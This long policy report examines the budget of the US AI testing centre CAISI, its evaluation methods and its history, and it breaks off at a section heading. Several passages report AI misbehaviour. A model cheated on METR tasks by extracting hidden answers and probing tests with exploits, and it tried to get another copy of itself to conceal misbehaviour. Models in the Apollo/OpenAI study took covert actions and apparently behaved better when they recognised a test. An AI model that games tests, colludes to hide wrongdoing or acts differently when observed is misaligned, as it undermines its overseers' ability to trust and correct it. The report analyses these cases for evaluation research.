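In NIST's request, the average salary for the 34 new posts is about $145,500, and benefits add about 37%, so one person costs roughly $200,000 a year. If CAISI spends $6 million on 30 people and $2 million on equipment, secure rooms, travel and outside specialists, it has $2 million left for running models.

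Now take a large agent evaluation with 100 tasks. Testers give the agent ten attempts at each task, because it may fail once and succeed the next time, and repeat everything in four set-ups, for example with and without safeguards and with two different sets of tools. That makes 100 × 10 × 4 = 4,000 runs. The price of a run depends on the model and on how long it works, so any single figure is a guess:

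| Assumed price of one run | Cost of the evaluation | Evaluations that $2m would buy |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $20,000 | 100 |
| $50 | $200,000 | 10 |
| $500 | $2m | 1 |

At $5 a run, computing is almost free, and the shortage is in staff to design the tasks and read the records. At $500 a run, which might be realistic for an agent that works for many hours, a single evaluation uses up the year's budget. Testers could save money by allowing fewer attempts or stopping the agent sooner, but this weak elicitation can make a capable model look harmless. If developers let CAISI use their models for free, the cost falls sharply, but CAISI then depends on their goodwill.

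The staffing assumption matters just as much. If CAISI had to spend $600,000 per person to compete with industry, the same $6 million would pay for 10 people instead of 30. NIST also plans to spend a smaller share of the money on staff than this example assumes. Pay and benefits make up only about a third of the $16 million increase, with much of the rest going to contracts, equipment and services. If CAISI divided its $10 million that way, it could afford about 16 people at $200,000 each.

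NIST's targets are modest given the costs in the cheaper rows of the table. It expects to publish four reports on frontier models in 2027 without the extra money and eight with it, which works out at $4 million for each additional report. This overstates the cost of a test, because the increase also pays for research and CAISI does a lot of work that it doesn't publish. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Still, the targets suggest that running the models is a fairly small part of the cost of a public evaluation.

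### Who wants CAISI to have more money?

People who agree on little else about AI support a larger budget. In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and 25 other organisations asked House appropriators to increase funding for NIST and CAISI. The signatories included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, two software trade groups, the software company Workday, Carnegie Mellon University and UC Berkeley. *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), published in the free-market Manhattan Institute's magazine, City Journal, argued that CAISI has the right focus but too little capacity. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, thinks CAISI will eventually need about $100 million a year, although his bill to make it permanent provides only $20 million.

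Many of these supporters stand to gain. Universities compete for federal research money, and software companies that build on other firms' models want someone else to check those models first. Safety groups want more testing, no matter who does it.

OpenAI's interest is more direct. The Associated Press reports that by August 2026 the company had asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. OpenAI would get expert testing at public expense, including classified testing that it can't buy elsewhere, and a clean result from a respected government laboratory would help it win cautious customers. A strong federal tester might also make lawmakers less likely to write stricter rules. The policy may still be good for everyone else, but these benefits raise the question of why OpenAI and its competitors shouldn't pay part of the bill. If Congress set and collected a compulsory fee, taxpayers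 would pay less and no company could cut off CAISI's income after a bad result.

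## How far can the tests be trusted?

A bigger budget would let CAISI run more tests, but officials also need to know how much they can infer from the results. Suppose a government worries that criminals will use a new model to break into company networks. Testers first have to specify who is attacking, what sort of network they want to enter, and what help they already have. They then choose tasks that represent such an attack, try to elicit the model's full ability, and score its attempts. Finally, they estimate how uncertain the score is and compare the score with a threshold, a level of ability at which the developer or the government has said it will act. A mistake at any one of these steps can make the result misleading.

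### Do the tasks match the threat?

A test is valid if it measures what the testers claim it measures. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), which borrows from the study of psychological testing, recommends that evaluators state their claim and decide whether it is about a criterion or a construct. A criterion is something they can observe directly, such as whether a model gets into a particular simulated network. A construct is an abstract quality, such as hacking ability, which they have to infer, and much of the argument about AI tests is over this inference.

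UK AISI tests how well AI models can hack with "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to takeover, and the institute estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. But nobody was defending the network, it lacked common security tools, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended systems once it had access to the network.

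A model can also fail a test for reasons unrelated to the threat being tested. The institute built another simulation, "Cooling Tower", around operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Mythos Preview got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary office computers and did not finish. The test therefore hardly examined its ability to attack industrial equipment, but someone who saw only the final score might have concluded that it was bad at this.

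Sceptics doubt that high scores on cyber tests translate into much real harm. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports their argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet no catastrophe followed its launch. This is a good reason not to treat a benchmark as a forecast. But it is fairly weak evidence that the ability is harmless, because safeguards on the released model could also explain the lack of a catastrophe, or attackers may not yet have learned to use it.

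### Did the testers try hard enough?

A model's score also depends on how much work the testers let it do. They usually measure this in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads or writes. UK AISI limits each attempt at its short hacking tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models from different years. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that this limit understates what the newest models can do. The limit in the network simulations is 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached it, so a well-funded criminal group would have reason to let the model run longer.

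The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science explains why testers can't always use identical conditions. To find out whether a prompt works better on one model than another, they should keep the prompt and settings the same, but to learn the most a model could do, they should look for the prompt that suits it best.

If testers try 50 prompts on the same questions and report the best result, some of the improvement will be luck. The network's guide calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, and recommends splitting the questions into separate sets. With 200 questions, testers might use 4 to explore, 150 to tune the prompts and 46 for the final score. But a smaller final set makes the score less precise. At a score of 80%, the standard error is about 5.9 percentage points with 46 questions, compared with 2.8 with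 all 200.

Even a well-elicited result applies only to the version tested. A few weeks after its first report on Mythos Preview, UK AISI received a later version of the model, which finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. A government that tests a model once, before release, may therefore have a good measurement of a version that the company no longer uses.

### Is the scoring right?

In February 2026 OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 programming problems taken from open-source software. It did so even though programming should be one of the easier subjects to mark, because testers can run the code and see whether it works. In each problem, the model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and hidden tests check the repair. OpenAI had published this version itself in 2024, after three software engineers reviewed each candidate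 problem.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3, one of the company's older models, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the hidden tests required details of one particular solution. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the problem, so a correct repair that used any other name would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description had not specified.

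OpenAI had picked problems that were hard for models, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 faulty problems alone are 16% of the total. If no honest solution could pass them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

The audit also found contamination, which means a model has seen test questions or answers during training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three could reproduce details of some problems or of the original repairs, in some cases word for word. Faulty tests lower scores and contamination raises them, so a reader could not tell whether a given score was too high or too low. Epoch AI now labels *SWE-bench Verified* "Flawed" on its page for the benchmark.

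OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement after its checks found fewer and milder cases of contamination in it. But OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were also broken.

A different problem is that models can cheat. In June, METR (2026), a research non-profit, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would take, that a model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had run in the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into its trial submissions to find out what the hidden tests were checking.

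| How METR treats a cheating attempt | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| It discards the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

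The best rule for scoring cheating depends on what someone wants to know. A company that wants software written to its instructions should count cheating as failure. But a security official might reasonably worry more about a model that can break into the test, because that takes some of the same skill as breaking into other systems. Testers can make cheating harder by cutting off the internet and sealing the test environment better, and they can use a second model to search the records for it. They should choose the scoring rule before they see the results, since otherwise they can pick whichever rule gives the answer they prefer.

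### Does the model behave differently in a test?

Tests of what a model tends to do can also mislead, because a model may behave well only when it recognises that someone is testing it. Apollo Research, a London organisation that looks for deception in AI systems, studied this with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). The researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a restriction or hiding information from the user. In 26 kinds of test that differed from the training, o3 took covert actions in 13% of cases before the training and 0.4% afterwards.

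The study found a thirtyfold drop in covert actions, to 0.4%, but part of that drop may have come from models getting better at spotting tests. The models' written reasoning often showed that they had noticed the test. They took fewer covert actions when the researchers increased this awareness, and more when the researchers reduced it. A model that behaves well in a test might therefore behave worse with real users. The study does show a real change in behaviour, but 0.4% is probably too low an estimate for ordinary use.

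Reading a model's reasoning can show that it suspects a test only if the model writes that suspicion down. The network's guide warns that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it, and describes measuring this unstated awareness as an open research question.

METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how this makes a good result hard to interpret. OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so visible, because OpenAI would probably notice something worse too. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR could become more worried, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR argues that a traditional test before release can't settle whether a model has done so, because outsiders would need deep access to the developer's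 internal systems.

### How much can ten runs show?

Even with perfect tasks and scoring, a small number of attempts leaves a lot of uncertainty. The first version of Mythos Preview that UK AISI tested finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and the newer checkpoint did so in 6 of 10. Ten attempts per version are too few to establish that the model had become twice as good.

An exact 95% interval gives the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. For 3 successes in 10, the interval is about 7% to 65%. At any lower rate, three or more successes would happen less than 2.5% of the time, and at any higher rate, three or fewer would. For 6 successes in 10, the interval is about 26% to 88%, so any true rate between 26% and 65% is compatible with both results.

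Overlapping intervals don't prove that the two versions were equally good, but comparing the versions directly doesn't settle the question either. If they were equally good and finished 9 of the 20 runs between them, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 37% of the time. Testers would need about 42 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true completion rate of 30% from one of 60%.

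Other evidence suggests that the newer checkpoint was better, including its success on Cooling Tower. Testers can also learn more from each attempt by counting the steps completed. The first version completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Small gaps in the number of full completions deserve less attention. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports 2 completions in 10 attempts for GPT-5.5, while AISI reported 3 in 10 in May, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

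The exact rate may not matter much to an attacker, though. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, because 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97. Even at 7%, the bottom of the interval, the chance is about 50%. If nobody notices the failed attempts, 3 successes in 10 are enough to show that the model's ability is dangerous, at least against networks like the simulated one.

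It is much harder to show that something almost never happens. Suppose testers try to get past a model's safeguards and fail every time. If each attempt has a probability p of success, the chance of no successes in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest value of p that the result doesn't rule out at 95% confidence. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, that value is roughly 3/n when n is large.

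| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Highest rate still plausible | Cost at $50 an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | $500 |
| 100 | 3% | $5,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | $50,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | $500,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or one in 10,000 | $1.5m |

Testers need about 30,000 runs without a failure to rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000. At $500 a run, this would cost $15 million, more than CAISI's budget for 2026. If one run produced a failure, they would need about 47,000 runs to support the same claim. Even at a failure rate of one in 10,000, about ten requests would get through each day if attackers made 100,000.

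The calculation also assumes that future requests resemble those in the test. But attackers choose the requests most likely to work and share the ones that do. A model could refuse 30,000 ordinary harmful requests and still comply every time with one strangely worded request that no tester had thought of.

Experiments with people have the same problem on a smaller scale. In the trial of 153 novices doing laboratory biology, 5.2% of those with language models completed the main workflow, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, or about four people against five. The researchers found no significant difference, but this does not show that the models gave no help. The language-model group did numerically better on four of the five individual tasks, and 68.8% of that group succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the internet-only group. When the researchers combined the tasks,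 they estimated that a language model multiplied the success rate by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial is good evidence against a huge effect from the models of mid-2025. It can't distinguish a modest benefit from none, partly because so few people in either group completed the workflow. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6%, the researchers would have needed about 640 participants, roughly four times as many as they had.

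Long-term trends are more reliable than single scores. In February 2026 UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete 80% of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any one model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI calculated a similar figure, 4.2 months, from METR's data on software. But AISI had only six tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and the newer Mythos Preview finished all six every time, so they can't show how much more it could do.

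Uncertainty matters most when an official compares a score with a threshold. A rule might, for example, apply extra restrictions to any model that finishes a simulation in at least 5 of 10 runs. A model with a true success rate of 40% would be restricted about 37% of the time, while one with a true rate of 60% would go unrestricted about 17% of the time. More runs would reduce both errors but would not establish whether 50% is a sensible threshold.

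Evaluators often rely on judgement at this last step. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's own safety framework. It had no robust measurement of the model's time horizon, so it relied on the general trend and on other test scores that OpenAI shared. This was probably reasonable, but the conclusion depended partly on information from the company whose model METR was assessing.

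### What NIST recommends

NIST produced two technical documents on evaluation in early 2026. AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, is the draft that CAISI opened for comment in January. The international network was still citing the draft in July. AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, came out as a finished publication on 19 February. Neither creates a legal duty. In August NIST released another draft on evaluation, AI 200-2, for comment.

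The international network's guide builds on the 800-2 draft and covers much the same steps, but the draft also gives advice on analysing and reporting results. It recommends that evaluators limit their claims to what the evidence supports and consider publishing results for individual questions and, as an emerging practice, full transcripts of what the model did. Most of this is standard scientific practice, but following it would have made several of the problems above easier to find.

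Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that the draft, which deals mainly with capability, should give equal weight to reliability. Two agents that each complete 80 of 100 tasks have the same accuracy, but they may not save the same amount of work. If one always fails the same 20 tasks, a company can give those to a person, but if the other fails a different 20 each time, a person has to check everything. The researchers ran 14 models more than 500 times and found that reliability improved only marginally between early 2024 and late 2025, while accuracy rose steadily. They describe these findings as preliminary.

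The argument is strongest for products that people depend on. It matters less for dangerous abilities, because an attacker who can keep trying doesn't need a reliable model. The draft would therefore be more useful if it told evaluators to choose a measure based on who will use the model and what happens when it fails.

AI 800-3 distinguishes between two kinds of accuracy, and many published scores leave unclear which one is meant. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the particular questions in a test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the much larger set of similar questions that the testers could have asked. Suppose a model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly every time and gets the other 40 wrong every time. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, but its generalized accuracy is uncertain by about 5.5 percentage points either way, because another 200 questions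 might have been easier or harder. NIST found that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. A government worried about real attacks should usually care about generalized accuracy, since attackers won't restrict themselves to the test's questions.

NIST's suggested method is a generalized linear mixed model, which is standard in other fields but seldom used in AI evaluation. Its simplest form uses the test results to estimate an ability a for each AI model and a difficulty d for each question, with the equation log(p / (1 − p)) = a − d, where p is the chance of a correct answer. A model with ability 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance for one of difficulty 2. Because the method accounts for question difficulty, it can often give narrower intervals from the same data.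 It requires more assumptions, but evaluators can check some of them.

The method can also find patterns that an average hides. Models scored about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on questions about whether an argument was logically valid. But compared with the logic questions, their results on the table problems varied less when they repeated the same question and more from one question to another. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the question-writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. A model that fails the "easy" questions in a weapons test may therefore still answer some of the hard ones correctly.

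### What a test can establish

A test can show that a model has an ability. If a model takes over a simulated network just once, and the testers can rule out cheating and leaked answers, they have shown that it can do so, even if its success rate remains uncertain.

A test can't show that a model is safe. A model may fail because it lacks the ability, or because the testers used poor prompts, stopped too early or chose the wrong tasks. Even if the testers correctly conclude that it can't hack a network, they have learned nothing about dangers they didn't test for. Failure is still useful evidence when a model is far below the level of concern. Two years before Mythos Preview, the best models could barely complete beginners' hacking tasks, so it was reasonable to infer that they couldn't take over a company. That kind of inference becomes much weaker as models approach the level of concern,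 which is when governments most need it.

Money can fix some of these problems fairly directly. It can pay for more attempts, longer tasks, experts to check the questions, and simulated networks with active defenders, which UK AISI is developing. It can also pay for tests on data that a model's developers have not seen. NIST has started a programme of such tests, beginning with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Better statistics may make some tests cheaper. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) describes a method that used 5 attempts per task to produce estimates close to those from 80. That would help with everyday comparisons, but no statistical method can find a rare failure that never occurs in the data.

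Standards are most useful where testers currently make different choices without explaining them. A common rule could require testers to say how they treated cheating, how many tokens they allowed, which version of the model they had and whether its safeguards were on. This would make results easier to compare and harder to manipulate. It would do little to fix a test built around a badly chosen threat, and a standard written too early might lead every tester to make the same mistake.

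Evaluation awareness is harder to fix, because nobody yet has a dependable way to tell whether a model has recognised a test without saying so. More research may help, and some people would slow development to allow time for it. Testers could also watch how models behave on real work inside the companies that build them, but they would need the companies' permission or a law that gives them access.

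## What has the US testing centre done?

No law gives CAISI access to a company's models, so it relies on voluntary agreements with developers. By May 2026 it had agreements with five companies and, by NIST's count, had completed more than 40 evaluations. Only a few of these are public, which makes CAISI hard to judge.

### From safety institute to standards centre

CAISI began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, which NIST set up after President Biden's executive order on AI. According to FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership*, its early tasks included evaluating models and writing guidance on red-teaming and watermarking (adding hidden marks that identify AI-generated content). In February 2024 it launched a consortium of more than 200 universities, unions, nonprofits and other organisations. In August 2024 it announced its first testing agreements,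 with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MeriTalk. NIST also lists joint tests with UK AISI of companies' models before their release.

President Trump repealed Biden's order within hours of taking office in January 2025. A month later, Fortune (2025) reported fears that job cuts at NIST would cripple or close the institute. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy & Technology, said closing it would do nothing to make American AI companies more competitive.

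On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute CAISI. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). He wanted the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Its other tasks include helping companies write voluntary security standards and looking for backdoors in foreign AI, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*.

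Lutnick's complaint about regulation applies more to Biden's order than to the institute. The order required developers to share safety data with the government, while the institute wrote voluntary guidance and tested models with the developers' permission. Trump had already repealed the order by June 2025.

The phrase "demonstrable risks" is problematic because often nobody can demonstrate a risk until someone has tested for it. The new name changed the testing less than many people expected. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes predictions that the centre would shift from safety to speeding up AI, but reports that it kept evaluating models. The centre got its current official name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in autumn 2026, when the administration was replacing "AI" with "SI" in its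 documents.

### What do the agreements allow?

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. The announcement did not mention Meta, although Gold's August CNN report, *‘It feels like early COVID’*, names it as one of three companies whose models broke into real-world systems in 2026.

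The agreements let CAISI test a model before and after its release. An early test gives the developer time to fix a problem before criminals can use the model. A later test can check the version the public gets, with its final safeguards. The agreements also allow CAISI to do research with the companies.

The safeguards that developers reduce or remove for CAISI usually have two layers. The model is trained to refuse dangerous requests, and separate software monitors the conversation and blocks what the model lets through. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a Chinese model, explains how the centre handled these layers in the American models it used for comparison. To measure what the models could do, CAISI had the blocking software switched off but left the trained refusals in place. To test the safeguards, it used the publicly available versions. Testing without the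 blocking software gets closer to a model's full ability, but a model that still refuses some tasks may look weaker than it is.

Industry liked the agreements. In Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*, Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said CAISI was the right place for this work and stressed that companies took part voluntarily. Voluntary participation is also the agreements' main weakness, since no company has a legal duty to act on what CAISI finds.

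NIST's figure of more than 40 evaluations includes tests of unreleased advanced models. If the count starts with the first agreements in August 2024, the average is about two a month, which is a lot for an office of roughly 30 people. But NIST did not list the evaluations or define "evaluation". One could be a few days of automated benchmarks and another could be weeks of red-teaming, so readers can tell little from the number about how thorough the work was.

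### The DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation

In April 2026, CAISI evaluated V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and published the results. The model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download it and run it on their own machines, so CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's cooperation. CAISI ran it on cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings and checked the setup by reproducing DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond.

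The testers used nine benchmarks in five subjects. Two of them, PortBench and a restricted set of abstract-reasoning puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, used questions that were not public. CAISI built PortBench to test whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language. The hacking benchmark, CTF-Archive-Diamond, has 285 difficult puzzles from a cybersecurity training platform at Arizona State University. The scores below are percentages from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*.

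| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32, estimated from a sample | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | 74 | 73 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench (programming) | 44 | 41 | 60 | 78 |
| FrontierScience | 74 | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90 | 87 | 91 | 96 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 46 | No score | 63 | 79 |
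| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97 | 90 | 92 | 100 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 93 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96 | 92 | 94 | 99 |
| **Overall rating** | **800** | **749** | **999** | **1,260** |

CAISI calculated the overall rating with the ability-and-difficulty formula described earlier, in which a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 460 points, so its odds are about 14 times higher. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 Pro would succeed about 7% of the time. CAISI compared V4 Pro's rating with those of earlier American models and concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, at roughly the level of GPT-5.

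DeepSeek's published scores suggest a much smaller gap. They put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. But DeepSeek's technical report placed the model "3 to 6 months behind" the best, according to *DeepSeek V4* by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. ChinaTalk thought the gap felt larger than that, which lends CAISI some support, although an impression is weaker evidence than a second set of tests.

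The scores also show how much the eight-month figure depends on the choice of benchmarks. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine and was one point behind on another. Most of its deficit comes from hacking, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, where it trailed by 14 to 17 points. Because CAISI weighted the five subjects equally, these three account for about half of the nine benchmarks' combined weight.

This pattern has two plausible explanations. DeepSeek may have trained on public questions, or tuned its model to them, so that only the non-public tests showed its real level. Or V4 Pro may be worse at these particular skills, in which case someone who wanted it for mathematics would find hardly any gap. We can't tell from the scores which is right. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. It also used SWE-Bench Verified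 two months after OpenAI had withdrawn its support for that benchmark.

Some of the findings were inconvenient for American companies. V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American competitor, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs. Across the seven, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI's decision to publish this suggests that it wasn't only trying to flatter American models.

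CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2 was broader. The centre tested whether attackers could hijack the model through instructions hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none of the 31 publicly known attacks it tried worked. GLM-5.2 also refused most openly malicious questions about hacking. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working exploits without describing a malicious purpose.

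According to the report, GLM-5.2 matched a US model from December 2025 in overall ability and one from February 2026 in hacking. GLM-5.2 came out in June, so hacking ability that first appeared in a closed American model was available about four months later in a model that anyone could download and strip of its safeguards. This helps officials decide how quickly to strengthen defences, and it is a good argument for publishing such reports.

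### Purchasing and shared benchmarks

CAISI has also signed a memorandum with the General Services Administration, the main federal purchasing agency. Under it, CAISI will help evaluate models for USAi, a platform where federal agencies can try out AI tools. These evaluations could have more effect than a published report, because an agency about to buy a model has a reason to read the results. However, the Wilson Center had found no public record of such use by August.

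Another part of NIST began its programme of tests on unseen data in July 2026, under the name AI Technology Evaluation. The programme guards against contamination, as PortBench does for programming.

In October 2026 CAISI's partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds tests and testing tools for AI, produced its first benchmark, DualChem. Its 600 questions cover chemistry with both harmless and dangerous uses, such as a method for making a useful substance that may also work for a harmful one. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that they were generally about 50% accurate, with the best at about 67%.

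Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a dangerous use. That isn't necessarily a failure, since a chemist may have a good reason to ask. More worryingly, refusals did not depend on the balance of risk and benefit. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low.

Sehwag said the team also wanted to learn how much a model could help a novice. That would take an uplift study with human participants, because DualChem tests only the models. The partnership took 20 months to produce its first benchmark, a long time when new models come out every few months. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said the company could easily build more benchmarks for any field the government cares about. He may be right, but Scale has a commercial interest in getting that work.

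### Lost directors and halted reports

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director in April 2026 and held the job for four days. The White House asked him to resign after realising he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post account cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the administration over limits on military use of its models. If having worked at a frontier developer can disqualify someone from running CAISI, the government will struggle to find a director who knows the models well.

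Burns's successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months. A department official said everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head while he looked for a permanent one, and the job was still vacant in November.

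CAISI deleted its May announcement of the three new agreements a few days after publishing it, at the White House's request. Sources told CNN that the White House thought the announcement would conflict with an executive order Trump was about to sign. But Transformer reported in July that CAISI was still testing frontier models.

In June, shortly after Trump signed the order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which carries a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources, describes a struggle over who should evaluate models. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. CNN's sources said CAISI also had to stay out of meetings between agencies.

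The halt was not complete. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) came out on 17 July, and by late August CAISI and UK AISI had published their joint assessment of Kimi K3. Both models are Chinese, and NIST has pointed out that the Action Plan requires CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models. Perhaps officials made an exception for them, although none appears in the press accounts of the halt. The GLM-5.2 report also includes some information about American models, but only because CAISI used them for comparison.

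Secrecy makes sense for details that would help an attacker or reveal classified information. But CAISI's reports mostly give scores and describe methods in general terms, so removing some details is easier to justify than withholding whole reports.

Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, according to the Associated Press. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wrote to Lutnick the same month about the lack of a permanent director.

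In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The information came from two former government officials who spoke anonymously. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISI.

Critics fear that the White House could change or bury findings that embarrass the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said people hope that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts can make policy in such institutions. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, thinks the administration is treating model safety as a national-security matter that needs secrecy, and that this leaves less attention for privacy, consumer protection and civil rights.

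Others argue that being closer to Trump could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, because independence had not brought CAISI much influence. Transformer reported that CAISI was only peripherally involved when the administration restricted Anthropic's models in June, even though it seems to have tested one of them days earlier. Before the new arrangement, the White House had already removed a director, deleted an announcement and stopped reports. It clearly could control CAISI without a closer reporting line, so the arrangement may have reduced the centre's independence less than critics fear. The loss would be more serious if staff began adjusting their findings to suit the officials they report to, which outsiders could hardly detect while the findings stay unpublished.

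### How well has CAISI met its aims?

CAISI's best work has been on foreign models. Its reports on Chinese systems explain their methods, compare the models with American ones and include some findings that a purely promotional report would have left out. CAISI has also become a contact point for industry, as Lutnick wanted. When CAISI's future was in doubt, OpenAI argued that the centre should keep its powers.

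NIST says the agreements with developers also support "voluntary product improvements", which is much harder to check. The safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable include no findings from CAISI. Outsiders can't tell whether CAISI found nothing in those models or found problems it could report only in secret.

For most of the 40 or more evaluations, nobody outside the government and the companies knows which models CAISI tested, how long it had, how many dangerous abilities it found or how often a developer changed something as a result. NIST could publish the model, dates and general subject of each test, and whether the developer made a change as a result, without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

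## What happened when voluntary testing met models thought dangerous?

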